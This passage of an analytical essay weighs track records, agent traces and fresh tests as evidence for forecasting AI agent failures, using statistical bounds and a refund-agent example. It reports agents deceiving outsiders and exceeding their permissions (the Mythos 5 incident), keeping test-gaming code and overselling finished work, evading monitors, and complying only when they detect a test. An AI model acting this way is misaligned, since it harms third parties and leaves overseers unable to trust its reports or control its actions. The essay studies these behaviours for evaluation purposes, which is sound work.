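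Kim and colleagues tried a larger change with GPT-5. Whenever it opened a file that at least three of six other models had also viewed, the scaffold added a message that the file was relevant. Success on 500 tasks rose from 66% to 69%. The researchers had used the traces to predict an increase, but one of this size could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

TRAJEVAL also requires a known correct fix. A firm could use it to compare agents on solved problems, but not to score an agent's work on a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

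### Agents that repeat themselves

Some measurements don't require a known solution. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran each of four models ten times on each of 200 questions that require facts from several documents. The models could search for documents, retrieve one or give an answer. Mehta counted the different sequences of actions each model took on each question, and called its behavior consistent if the ten runs followed at most two sequences and inconsistent if they followed four or more.

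| Model | Accuracy when consistent | Accuracy when inconsistent | Correlation of variability with accuracy, allowing for difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 41.2% | −0.49 |
| GPT-5 | 85.9% | 53.1% | −0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 60.3% | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.3% | 64.7% | −0.16 |

The gap in accuracy is large for every model, but much of it comes from differences in how hard the questions are. Suppose an agent gets 95% of easy questions right and 20% of hard ones, however consistently it acts. If 90 of its 100 consistent questions are easy, its accuracy on them is 87.5%. If only 40 of its 100 inconsistent questions are easy, its accuracy on those is 50%. The gap is 37.5 points, even though consistency would not help the firm predict accuracy if it already knew how hard each question was.

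Mehta therefore estimated difficulty from the average accuracy of all four models. After controlling for difficulty, the relationship was substantial for Gemini, weak for GPT-5 and Llama, and absent for Claude. Claude was consistent and correct on 68% of the questions, which left little variation to analyse.

On the 36 hardest questions, a scoring artefact initially reversed the gap for three of the four models, so that consistent behavior went with lower accuracy. Behavior was consistent in 61 combinations of a model and a hard question, and 52 of these were marked wrong. About 30% of those 52 marks were mistaken, because the scoring rule rejected answers such as "Pasek and Paul" when the official answer was "Pasek & Paul". When Mehta used a rule based on overlapping words, accuracy was 9 to 16 points higher with consistent behavior for all four models. The other 70% or so were genuine errors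 that the agent repeated, as can happen when an agent misunderstands a question and makes the same mistake ten times.

Mehta also tested how well consistency could identify wrong answers. The test used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failure looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives 0.5, and the best measure for each model scored between 0.62 and 0.78. In a separate comparison on three of the models, consistency scored 0.65 to 0.74, while the models' stated confidence scored 0.48 to 0.55.

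However, the best measure for three of the four models was how much the final answers varied, which requires repeated runs but no traces. The number of action sequences worked best only for Gemini. The study is good evidence for running an agent more than once, but weaker evidence for examining its steps.

It also gives a reason not to treat the steps of one run as separate pieces of evidence. Taking the majority answer from three runs raised accuracy by at most two points, because an early wrong action often committed the agent to a wrong path. A thirty-step run may contain one bad decision and its consequences, making it much less informative than thirty separate cases.

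### Nine runs out of 43

In July 2026, UK AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of the runs, it found a total of 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organizations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%.

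All nine runs count equally toward that rate, but they differed greatly in gravity, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). In the worst, the model used deception against a software developer unconnected to the exercise and carried on after people objected. In six of the other eight, the model tried to get into the evaluation's own computer. Some of the others also involved outsiders, but there is no confirmed case of the model compromising a system.

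The rate also depends on the conditions of the test. UK AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber operations were off. XenoSpectrum adds that some challenges mistakenly forbade the intended route to the solution. In seven of ten runs with this mistake, Mythos 5 tried that route anyway. A firm that used the model for refunds should be concerned about what the agent will do when the rules leave it no way to finish a task, but it would be wrong to expect misconduct in 21% of cases.

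Researchers can also use transcripts to run experiments, which they can't do with a count alone. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the worst run and stopped it just before a decisive step. They edited the model's summary of its work to add evidence that the target was a real person outside the exercise, and let the model continue in a simulation that could not affect anyone. With 16 such edits, the model went ahead in every sample, although it usually acknowledged when asked separately that doing so would harm a real person. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it went ahead in only 3 of 25 samples.

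This is more useful to a forecaster than the 21% rate. It suggests that giving this model more facts about who might get hurt would have little effect, and that a clear prohibition would usually work, but not reliably enough for a serious risk. The count of nine runs could not have supported either prediction.

Still, the investigators ran these experiments after the harm had come to light. In a September 2026 assessment of four related incidents, one of which also involved Mythos 5, Anthropic acknowledged that its tests before release had not warned of misconduct this severe. It had never run a test in which a cybersecurity exercise had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Like track records, traces cover only the situations an agent has met, so they can miss a dangerous tendency that appears in other situations.

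### Wrong labels and lucky features

Measurements of individual decisions also depend on the grader. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) presents a method that uses a language model to find the step where a failed run went wrong. The method was right in 50.2% of cases on average, even when guesses up to three steps too early counted as correct. Asking the same model directly 40 times and taking a majority vote was less accurate and cost slightly more.

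Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for a specific behavior is much easier than carrying out a long task, so a model that is unreliable as an agent can still be a competent grader. That is plausible for a well-defined act such as sending a refund command too early. Deciding which of fifty steps caused a run to fail is harder, so firms should trust a model's answers about that less.

Even a fairly accurate grader can distort a comparison when the behavior is uncommon. Suppose that the skip rates of 4% and 8% had come from a language model that catches 90% of real skips and wrongly flags 3% of the other cases. The true rate is then

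true rate = (observed rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

This gives 1.1% for version A and 5.7% for version B. B now looks five times as careless as A, up from twice with the raw labels. The correction is also sensitive to the false alarm rate, and if that rate were 3.5%, A's true rate would be only 0.6%. People therefore need to check a sample of the labels, including plenty of cases that the grader did not flag.

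People also disagree. A second member of Kim's team independently sorted 100 failures using the team's written rule. With three categories, the labels matched in 90% of cases, and κ, the usual statistic for agreement, was 0.80. Since κ is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), these figures imply that about half of the labels would have matched by chance. With all six categories, κ fell to 0.68. High agreement shows that people can apply a rule in the same way, but the rule may still measure the wrong thing.

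Traces also contain so many features that some will match the outcomes by luck. If a researcher tests 20 unrelated features, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance that at least one appears to work is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Mehta's AUROC range has a mild form of this problem because it uses the best-performing measure for each model, though the gap in accuracy between consistent and inconsistent behavior remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The usual safeguard is to choose the feature and its threshold on one set of runs, then test them on another. Kim and colleagues did part of this by fixing their thresholds on 50 runs before the second person began labelling.

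### Harmless decisions, doubtful reasons and cost

Many decisions that look bad do no harm. All but six of version A's skipped checks were harmless. In Kim's study, agents opened roughly 8 to 12 times as many files as the fix required, which looks wasteful, but the better models still solved most of the tasks. A supporter of track records can reasonably argue that a firm should care about results and not restrict how agents reach them.

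Kirgis and colleagues answer that evaluations are meant to predict, so it matters whether a success would survive a small change in the model, the scaffold or the surroundings. The 114 harmless skips may have been harmless only because those customers were honest. But the firm still needs outcomes before it can estimate harm from skips, so measuring decisions requires at least some track record.

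Interpreting an agent's stated reasons requires more caution than interpreting its actions. Anthropic first reported that its models attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation, but in September it said that it should not have made such a strong claim based on what the models wrote. When its researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, the copies were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards carrying on. The model's written reasoning also misled a new monitoring system, which accepted that the environment was simulated and would have missed the incident.

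A stated reason can help predict an agent's conduct even if it isn't the real cause. If an agent usually writes that its surroundings are simulated before it breaks a rule, that sentence is a warning sign. But Järviniemi and colleagues found that correcting the belief often didn't correct the conduct. In other work on why models misbehave, Anthropic treats written reasoning as one clue among several, including the alternatives open to the model and how its behavior changes in similar runs.

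Reading traces can also be expensive, because a single trace may contain millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). A firm with a fixed budget might learn more by running additional cases instead. Kirgis and colleagues think log analysis is usually cheaper, because a grader reads a finished log a few times, while an agent processes its growing history at every step. They give no general figures for the two costs, and which is cheaper will depend on how long the runs are and how many the firm needs to read.

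Screening reduces the work of reviewing traces. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%, to a language model for review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four because the set left out some runs that also had internet access. A simple first stage saves work only if it does not discard the important cases. For version B, a program can search all 300 traces for skipped checks, and a person can then read the 24 it flags, plus a sample of the rest to see what it missed.

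## The case for testing the current version afresh

By reading all 300 of version B's traces, the firm can learn how B treated those customers, but not how B will treat a customer unlike any of them. The findings may also not apply to version C. People who hold the third view therefore put less weight on past conduct of either kind. They would test the version about to go into service, in conditions like those it will meet.

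An agent's policy is the rule for what it does in every situation, but a track record shows only what it did in the situations it has faced. Because different policies can produce the same outcome score, *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (2026) recommends analysing trajectories as well, but different policies can also produce the same trajectories. For example, an agent that always checks a customer's identity and one that checks only for refunds below $2,000 will produce identical trajectories until somebody asks for a refund of $2,000 or more.

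### Predicting an agent from perfect data

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, asked how serious this problem is for an observer with unlimited data. They describe the agent as if it used an internal causal model, a set of equations for how each variable in its surroundings depends on the others and on hidden factors. The agent chooses the decision with the highest expected utility (its measure of success) according to that model. They require the equations only to match the agent's behavior, and make no claim about what happens inside a neural network.

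They also assume that the agent is competent, or "grounded", meaning that its internal model gives the correct probabilities of what will follow each decision it could take in the familiar environment. The observer knows these probabilities too, even for decisions the agent usually avoids. This is more than a firm would learn from a track record and a full set of traces together. But the observer cannot see the internal model, and many internal models may fit the same data.

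Then something in the environment shifts. The agent is weakly predictable under the shift if the observer can rule out at least one decision because no internal model that fits the data makes it the best one. The agent is strongly predictable if the same decision is best under all of those models, so that the observer knows what the agent will do. Weak predictability is enough for safety when the observer can rule out the dangerous decision.

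### A medical agent with two possible internal models

In their example, an agent chooses between two treatments, here called S and T. Success also depends on the patient's blood pressure, which is either 0 or 1, and on a hidden factor that divides patients into five equally common types. Each cell in the last three columns gives the result of S, then of T.

| Patient type | Blood pressure now | Result now | Pressure fixed at 1, internal model 1 | Pressure fixed at 1, internal model 2 |
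|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | fails, works | fails, works | fails, works |
| 2 | 0 | fails, works | fails, fails | works, fails |
| 3 | 0 | works, fails | fails, works | works, fails |
| 4 | 1 | works, works | works, works | works, works |
| 5 | 0 | fails, fails | fails, works | works, fails |
| **Success rate** | | **40%, 60%** | **20%, 80%** | **80%, 40%** |

Both internal models give the same results for today's patients. An agent with either one would choose T, and you couldn't tell which it had from any record of its decisions or outcomes. Suppose the hospital wants to use the agent for people who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at level 1. With internal model 1 the agent would still choose T, but with internal model 2 it would switch to S. The models' predictions differ only for patient types 2, 3 and 5. Nobody has ever seen these patients at level 1, so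 the data fit any prediction about them at that level.

The observer can still set limits. T already works at level 1 for types 1 and 4, who make up 40% of patients, and the second drug changes nothing for them. T's success rate after the change must therefore be at least 40%. It could be as high as 100% if T also works for everyone else. In general, for each decision,

lowest rate = share of all cases that already have the new condition and succeed

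highest rate = lowest rate + share of all cases that do not have the new condition

For S, the range is 20% to 80%. The observer can rule out a decision only if its highest possible rate is below another decision's lowest. The ranges for S and T overlap, so the agent is not even weakly predictable. T could be anywhere from 40 points worse than S to 80 points better.

The result would be different if most patients already had the new condition. Suppose that 90% were at level 1, and that T worked for 80% of the patients at that level and S for 30%. The rate for T would then be between 0.9 × 80% = 72% and 82%, and the rate for S between 0.9 × 30% = 27% and 37%, so the observer could be sure that the agent would not choose S.

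The ranges widen if the agent is less than perfectly competent. When Bellot and colleagues allowed its probabilities to be slightly wrong (by a total of up to 0.1), T could be up to 55 points worse than S, rather than 40. They found that T could be up to 64 points worse if the agent pursues its own idea of health, which agrees with the real measure at least 90% of the time when a patient recovers. And if the observer knows that blood pressure has changed but not how, no amount of data rules out any decision.

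### More data or more varied data

More patients from the same clinic would not narrow these ranges. T's range would still be 60 points wide after a million more, because the observer already knows exactly what happens there. This is a problem for both counting outcomes and measuring decisions, since the observer in the example has complete data on both. A language model's trace may also contain written reasoning, which could be evidence for one internal model over another, but the Mythos 5 investigation showed how misleading such reasoning can be.

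Bellot and colleagues proved that the ranges can narrow when the agent is competent in several environments and the observer has data from each. Suppose the refund firm plans to take all requests by phone and to accept only goods bought from partner shops. If 5% of its present cases are phone calls about partner goods, the range for each of the agent's possible actions is 95 points wide. A trial in which every request comes by phone and 40% concern partner goods would reduce the width to 60 points. A trial with both changes would reduce it to zero, but that trial would be a fresh test in the new conditions.

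The choice of conditions can matter more than the number of cases. *Beyond Local Accuracy* (2026) compares seven hand-written policies for answering questions, including one that updates its answers correctly, one that ignores relevant changes and one that reacts to any change at all. All seven give the same responses to the original questions, but the evaluator can tell all seven apart after adding edited versions, including sham edits.

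The refund firm could do the same with version B's 24 skipped checks. B may skip the check when a customer has already given a user ID, or when a customer is impatient. If all the customers in those 24 cases were impatient and had given an ID, another 300 similar cases would not show which explanation is right. The firm could probably find out by running a few dozen test conversations, some with patient customers who give an ID and some with impatient customers who don't.

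### What the record is a record of

So far the agent has stayed the same while its surroundings changed, but firms also replace the agent. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) represent an agent as A = (M, Σ, P), where M is the language model, Σ is its external state (persona, memories and standing rules) and P is the protocol that sets out its task. Operators often replace M, reload the old Σ and expect the agent to behave as before.

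Kang and colleagues gave three models the same persona and the same memories of resisting pressure. The models then worked through 96 scenarios from 12 regulated fields, and a follow-up message challenged each decision. Gemma 4 kept to the rules in 97.1% of runs, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 94.5% and GLM-5.3-Flash in 93.8%. Swapping GLM for DeepSeek made no more difference than rerunning the same model. Swapping GLM for Gemma changed the rate by 3.3 points, and GLM broke the rules about twice as often as Gemma (6.2% of runs against 2.9%). The gap between Gemma and DeepSeek was only just statistically significant, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons.

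Before the scenarios, all three models promised strong compliance in every run, so an operator could not have found these differences by asking them. The persona and memories raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points but had no measurable effect on the other two models, so instructions that helped one model produce a good record may do nothing for its replacement. Kang and colleagues advise testing each change of model under pressure before relying on it.

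An agent's conduct can also depend on the work it inherits. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) reports on tasks in which a weaker model had cheated or written a false record before a new model took over. Flagship models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic handled 97% of these tasks properly when they worked on them from the start, but only 81% when they inherited the session. In one case, an earlier model had added a line of code solely to pass a faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 took over, called the test a typo, kept the line and reported that all tests passed.

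A firm therefore has to decide which versions of an agent its track record covers. The strictest rule counts any change as a new version, so an agent with a memory becomes a new version after every customer and its record applies to no future case. Under the loosest rule, the record belongs to whatever currently carries the product's name. *Synergy* (2026) argues for giving agents a lasting identity so that they can build a reputation and others can delegate to them based on a track record. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) likewise holds that identity should survive authorised changes, since an agent can outlive a chat, a model version or a host computer. A lasting identity is a sensible basis for deciding who is accountable for an agent, but to forecast the agent's conduct, the firm needs to know whether the parts that changed affect the conduct it cares about.

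Safety engineers face a similar problem when they replace a system with a long history or move it to a new context. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, note that assessors have long used the records of older systems to judge new ones, mostly for mechanical equipment, and that software makes this harder. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, propose a compromise between counting old evidence in full and discarding it. An assessor states how confident she is that the new context is no worse than the old one. The method then calculates the lowest confidence in the system's safety that is consistent with this judgement, her other assumptions and the data.

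In their example, a self-driving car goes from winter to summer driving, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand winter scenarios without a failure then provide about as much evidence as 120 in summer. More winter driving eventually adds almost nothing, because the remaining doubt comes from the assumptions. The refund firm can't use the same ratio, because the car itself doesn't change in the example and version A's record includes six failures. But an assessor using this method has to explain why the new system should be at least as safe, while a firm can carry over A's error rate without giving any such explanation.

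### The gap between a test and real use

A fresh test gives evidence that is clearly about the current version, but its situations may resemble real use less than the old cases did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes the resulting problem as an "evaluation gap", meaning that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice.

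Tests of a model have three main weaknesses. Many benchmarks fail to measure the ability they are supposed to, for instance because a model can reach the right multiple-choice answer by a shortcut. Good scores can also hide bad conduct. In one study, models fine-tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models. Finally, testers cannot think of everything. For example, researchers have got past models' safety training just by putting harmful requests in the past tense.

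The study of warm models supports the third view's claim that an old record can become out of date, since a change of version altered conduct. But it undermines the view's case for fresh tests, since a standard set would not have detected the change.

A fresh test is also a sample of past conduct by the time anyone acts on it, so the argument about policies applies to it in full. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves a version of this argument for agents that can pick up signs of being tested. A finite set of tests can show only that such an agent belongs to the class of agents that comply when tested. Santos-Grueiro also fine-tuned a small Llama model that complied perfectly when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation and less consistently when the signal was only implicit. This shows that such models can exist and are easy to make, but not how common they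 are.

Being real is a condition, like blood pressure in the medical example, and laboratory tests contain no cases that have it. If the agent can tell tests from real use, its success rate in real use could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, however many tests it passes. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) points out that mixing in some real cases doesn't help if the evaluator reports only an average. Given equal numbers of tests and real cases, an agent that breaks a rule in 5% of both has the same average as one that breaks it in 0% of tests and 10% of real cases.

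Version A's record covers real customers but an earlier version of the agent, and a laboratory test of B would use invented customers. B's 300-case trial tests the current version on real customers, but it is small, and the firm may soon serve different people. Deployment simulation comes close to testing B on real customers at a larger scale, because it uses real past conversations.

### Possible agents and actual agents

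People who rely on track records or traces can reasonably reply that the ranges in the medical example allow for every internal model that fits the data, including many that no training process would ever produce. A range that holds for all possible agents may be far wider than experience with actual agents justifies.

Machine learning has faced a similar objection. According to the "no free lunch" theorems, no learning method beats chance on unseen cases when its results are averaged over all possible patterns in the data. Learning methods still work in practice, which *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) attributes to simple structure that real datasets share and that neural networks tend to favor. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) similarly explains that a preference for simple patterns doesn't help on average over all patterns, but can help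 greatly when the true pattern is not among the most complex. A forecaster could apply the same reasoning to agents, and consider it unlikely that an agent would stop checking identities at exactly $2,000 unless something in its training or instructions explained the threshold.

The analogy has limits. Neither internal model in the medical example is obviously simpler than the other, so the observer could not use a preference for simplicity to predict which treatment to expect. Behaving well only when tested isn't a complicated policy either, since Santos-Grueiro produced it with a simple fine-tuning procedure.

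Results from real models are more persuasive. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a method that rates test questions on 18 scales for the abilities and knowledge they require, then builds an ability profile for each model from its results. Across 15 models and 63 tasks, these profiles predicted success on individual questions better than rival methods did, especially on new tasks and benchmarks. This shows that past results can support forecasts about unfamiliar questions if the forecaster also records what each question requires. But ADeLe predicts whether a model will answer correctly, not whether it will break a rule. It also needs results from the model in question, so it answers the argument about new situations much better than the argument about new versions.

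The study by Kang and colleagues gives some support to both sides on whether new versions need fresh testing. Replacing the entire language model changed compliance by at most 3.3 percentage points, far less than the theory allows. But in a business that handles a million regulated decisions a year, a drop of that size would mean about 33,000 more violations annually.

Bellot and colleagues accept that prior knowledge about how an agent makes decisions would narrow their ranges, and a history of earlier replacements is one source of that knowledge. If a firm had replaced its refund agent ten times and the skip rate had changed by half a point each time, it could reasonably rely on most of the old record and test only what was new. But the firm in the example has replaced its agent once, and the skip rate doubled.

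## How much each kind of evidence says about rare failures

Version B's higher skip rate matters to the firm only if it leads to wrongful refunds, and B made none in its 300 trial cases. A short calculation gives the highest failure rate consistent with that record.

Suppose that every case has the same chance p of ending in a wrongful refund, whatever happened in the others. The chance of n cases in a row without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

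(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For version B, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. At any higher rate, the trial would have had more than a 95% chance of producing at least one wrongful refund. But 1% is five times version A's rate, so B could be much safer than A or several times worse. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the firm would need about 3,000 clean cases. If one wrongful refund turned up, it would need about 4,700 cases in total.

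Unlike the bound, the Beta model's expected failure rate for B is a forecast. It was 0.33% or 0.13%, depending on the prior, and 300 cases are too few to show which prior was better.

### Miles without a death

The classic version of this problem is how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability, which *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated. Human drivers in the United States cause roughly one death per 100 million miles. According to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do at least as well. This is the rule of three again, applied to a death rate slightly above one per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need more than 12 years to cover that distance.

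Kalra and Paddock found that demonstrating the safety of self-driving cars would in some cases take hundreds of billions of miles, and concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries. The manufacturer would also change the software many times before such a test ended.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to an engineering mailing list, a safety researcher replied that this reasoning ignores everything about a car except its mileage. Nobody would develop a self-driving car without precautions that give some confidence before testing, and miles without an accident add to that confidence. The researcher still thinks strong claims are hard to prove, because confidence after testing depends heavily on confidence before it.

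Software agents can build up cases much faster than cars build up miles, but they may also need a much lower failure rate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that in a future where more than a billion people run agents continuously, even a one-in-a-billion chance of failure could produce many failures. By the rule of three, ruling out a failure rate above one in a billion would take three billion runs without a failure.

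### What the skipped checks add

Precursors can reduce the number of cases needed. If wrongful refunds happen only after a skipped identity check, then

rate of wrongful refunds = skip rate × chance of a wrongful refund after a skip

Version A skipped the check in 4% of cases, and 5% of those skips (6 of 120) led to a wrongful refund. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.2%, which is already known from A's track record. The same calculation gives a new estimate for version B, which skipped the check in 8% of cases. If B's skips lead to wrongful refunds as often as A's, its expected rate is 8% × 5% = 0.4%, twice A's rate.

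At A's skip rate, the firm would expect 12 skips in 300 cases, and the chance of 24 or more is about 0.1%. But the firm can't tell the two versions apart by their wrongful refunds. A clean record has a 55% chance at A's rate of 0.2% and a 30% chance at 0.4%. If the firm initially thought these two rates were equally likely, B's clean record would raise the probability of the lower one to only 65%.

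A standard formula shows how much larger the trial would have to be. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates p₁ and p₂, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the firm needs roughly this many cases of each version:

n ≈ 6.18 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

When the skip rate doubles from 4% to 8%, n is about 430. When the wrongful refund rate doubles from 0.2% to 0.4%, n is about 9,200. The firm can notice a doubling in skips with about one-twentieth of the cases it would need for wrongful refunds, because skips are twenty times as common.

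### Six events and other routes to harm

The 5% is the weak point because it rests on only six wrongful refunds. The exact 95% interval for 6 out of 120 is 1.9% to 10.6%. Multiplying it by B's skip rate gives a wrongful refund rate for B of between 0.15% and 0.85%, before allowing for error in the skip rate itself. The top of that range is not far below the 1% that the rule of three gave without the traces.

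A's 5% rate may also not apply to B. If B skips the check mainly for customers who have already given a user ID, its skips may be less dangerous than A's. B's record is too short to settle this, because even if each skip had a 5% chance of leading to a wrongful refund, all 24 would turn out harmless 29% of the time. If the firm has good reason to think the two versions' skips are equally dangerous, it should pool them. Pooling gives six wrongful refunds in 144 skips, or 4.2%, which lowers B's forecast to 0.33%.

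Harm can also arrive by another route, such as a misread date of purchase, so the full formula has a second term:

rate of harm = skip rate × chance of harm after a skip + (1 − skip rate) × chance of harm without a skip

Version A carried out the check in 2,880 cases and made no wrongful refunds, so the rule of three puts the upper limit on its chance of harm without a skip at about 0.1%. Version B has only 276 such cases, which puts its limit at about 1.1%. For Version B, harm without a skip could therefore be more than twice as likely as harm through a skip, which is what the firm has been measuring. Counting more skips would not reveal this, so the firm still needs a track record.

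New kinds of failure can keep appearing for a long time. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) analyzed SWE-chat, a public collection of real sessions with coding agents. They used a language model to identify failures and sorted them into 538 categories. They then drew sessions at random, as a tester would, and tracked the chance that the next session would contain a category of failure not yet seen. That chance started at about 15% and fell slowly to below 10%. On average, a tester needed 3,045 sessions to establish with 95% confidence that the chance was below 10%.

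The result depends on how finely one divides failures into categories, and most of the 538 may not be serious. But the method solves a practical problem with the rule of three, which assumes that the firm decides the number of cases in advance. A firm that keeps checking the results and stops when they look good will be overconfident. Li and colleagues' bound remains valid however often the firm checks. They acknowledge that it doesn't account for how harmful a failure is, and that no amount of sampling can put a limit on the expected harm if an event too rare to detect could do unlimited damage.

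### Why a long run is not many cases

Decisions within a run are not independent, because one early mistake can shape all the later steps. If each of B's 300 runs contained 20 decisions, the firm would have 6,000 decisions to study, but it would be wrong to use n = 6,000 in the rule of three.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses a standard correction for this kind of dependence:

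effective number = total number / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the number of observations in each group and ρ is the correlation between observations in the same group. For 6,000 decisions in groups of 20, the correction gives:

| Correlation within a run | Effective number of decisions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6,000 |
| 0.1 | 2,069 |
| 0.5 | 571 |
| 1 | 300 |

With a correlation of 0.5, 6,000 decisions without a failure would give an upper bound on the failure rate of about 0.5% per decision, ten times the 0.05% calculated from the raw count. Kaur treats using the effective number this way as an approximation and recommends modeling the dependence statistically where it matters.

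Repeated answers to the same question cause a similar problem. Anthropic tested its older model Claude 2 on 328 harmful prompts, sampled five answers to each, and reported that four prompts had produced an answer more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur points out that this gives a usable rate per prompt, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%, but not a rate per answer, which is what matters to users. Calculating the rate per answer would require knowing how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful.

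Separate runs can be dependent too. If all six of version A's wrongful refunds went to one fraudster who had found a story that worked, they are closer to one event than to six, and the interval for the 5% is much too narrow.

### Harsh braking and later insurance claims

Motor insurers have both kinds of evidence about the same people. Claims are a driver's track record, and a device in the car can measure driving between claims. Jin and Vasserman's *Buying Data from Consumers* (2021) compares the two kinds of evidence using data on more than a million customers of a US insurer from 2012 to 2016. New customers could agree to have the device in their car for up to six months. It recorded mileage, night driving, high speeds and harsh braking, which the insurer combined into a single score.

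In the six months after monitoring ended, drivers whose scores were one standard deviation worse than average made 29% more claims, in a model that controlled for the information the insurer used to set prices, including earlier accidents and traffic violations. Adding the drivers' claims to the model barely changed this estimate. The driving score therefore improved predictions beyond what the track record alone provided.

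Jin and Vasserman attribute the result to how rare claims are. The average customer made one liability claim every ten years. A driver who makes claims at that rate has about a 95% chance of getting through six months without one, and a driver who is twice as dangerous has about a 90% chance. Six months of driving data can separate the two much better than six months of claims.

This is good evidence that measured behavior can predict better than a short record of rare harm, but it slightly overstates how well decisions predict. Part of the score is mileage, and people who drive further have more accidents even if they are equally careful. The drivers had also volunteered, and they were about 30% safer while the device was in the car, so anyone who predicted later claims from their monitored driving would have expected too few.

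The insurer had two other advantages over the refund firm. It made forecasts about the same drivers it had measured, but the firm wants to use version A's failures to interpret version B's skips. The insurer could also compare monitored drivers' scores with more than 10,000 of their claims, while the firm has six wrongful refunds.

The choice of precursor matters as well. Simon, Trufin and Denuit (2023), in *Bivariate Poisson Credibility Model and Bonus-Malus Scale for Claim and Near-Claim Events*, found that braking clearly distinguished Belgian drivers who had caused accidents from those who had not, while acceleration, cornering and speed did not. Their main dataset contained 29,167 emergency braking events and 1,111 at-fault claims. After adjusting for the driver and the car, they estimated a correlation of 0.54 between a driver's underlying tendencies to brake hard and to cause accidents.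 Some of this correlation may come from braking during the accidents themselves, since drivers also braked harshly on more than half of the days with a claim. A firm looking for precursors should therefore exclude anything the agent does after the harm begins.

### Severe misconduct in real coding sessions

Some serious misconduct by AI agents is common enough to count directly. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organization Transluce, some from SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own work. A language model searched the sessions for monitor evasion, in which the agent weakens a check or review without permission, and overselling, in which it makes its work sound more complete or better tested than it is. A case counted as severe if the conduct was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as sending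 unreviewed code straight into a live product.

| Sessions | Behavior | Any case | Severe case |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | Monitor evasion | 14.7% | 1.9% |
| SWE-chat | Overselling | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| Transluce | Monitor evasion | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Transluce | Overselling | 5.7% | 0.1% |

If 2% of sessions contained a severe case, a firm that examined 149 independent sessions would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. To notice that a new version had halved the rate, it would need about 1,800 sessions of each version. Many firms could collect that many within weeks, but they would still have to read the traces, because a user who believes a false report of success won't record a failure.

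The two sets of sessions also show that a statistical bound that is correct for one set can be far too low for another. In Transluce's own work, the rate of severe monitor evasion was 0.0% in 3,671 sessions, which means at most one case and a 95% upper bound of about 0.1%. The rate in SWE-chat was nearly twenty times that bound. Transluce notes that many coding sessions have no review process for an agent to evade, which may explain part of the gap.

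The share of overselling sessions that were severe also differed, from about 5% in SWE-chat to about 2% in Transluce's own work. Someone who measured only the overall rate of overselling in Transluce's work, and assumed that 5% of those sessions were severe, would have forecast more than twice as many severe cases as there were. Transluce's work had too few severe cases to measure that error precisely.

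The cases here were also not independent. A single user accounted for 41 of the severe cases of monitor evasion, almost half of the total, possibly because that user's sessions had explicit rules on code review. The 1.9% rate is therefore a less reliable estimate for a typical user than it would be if the cases had come from many users.

### What a clean red-team test can prove

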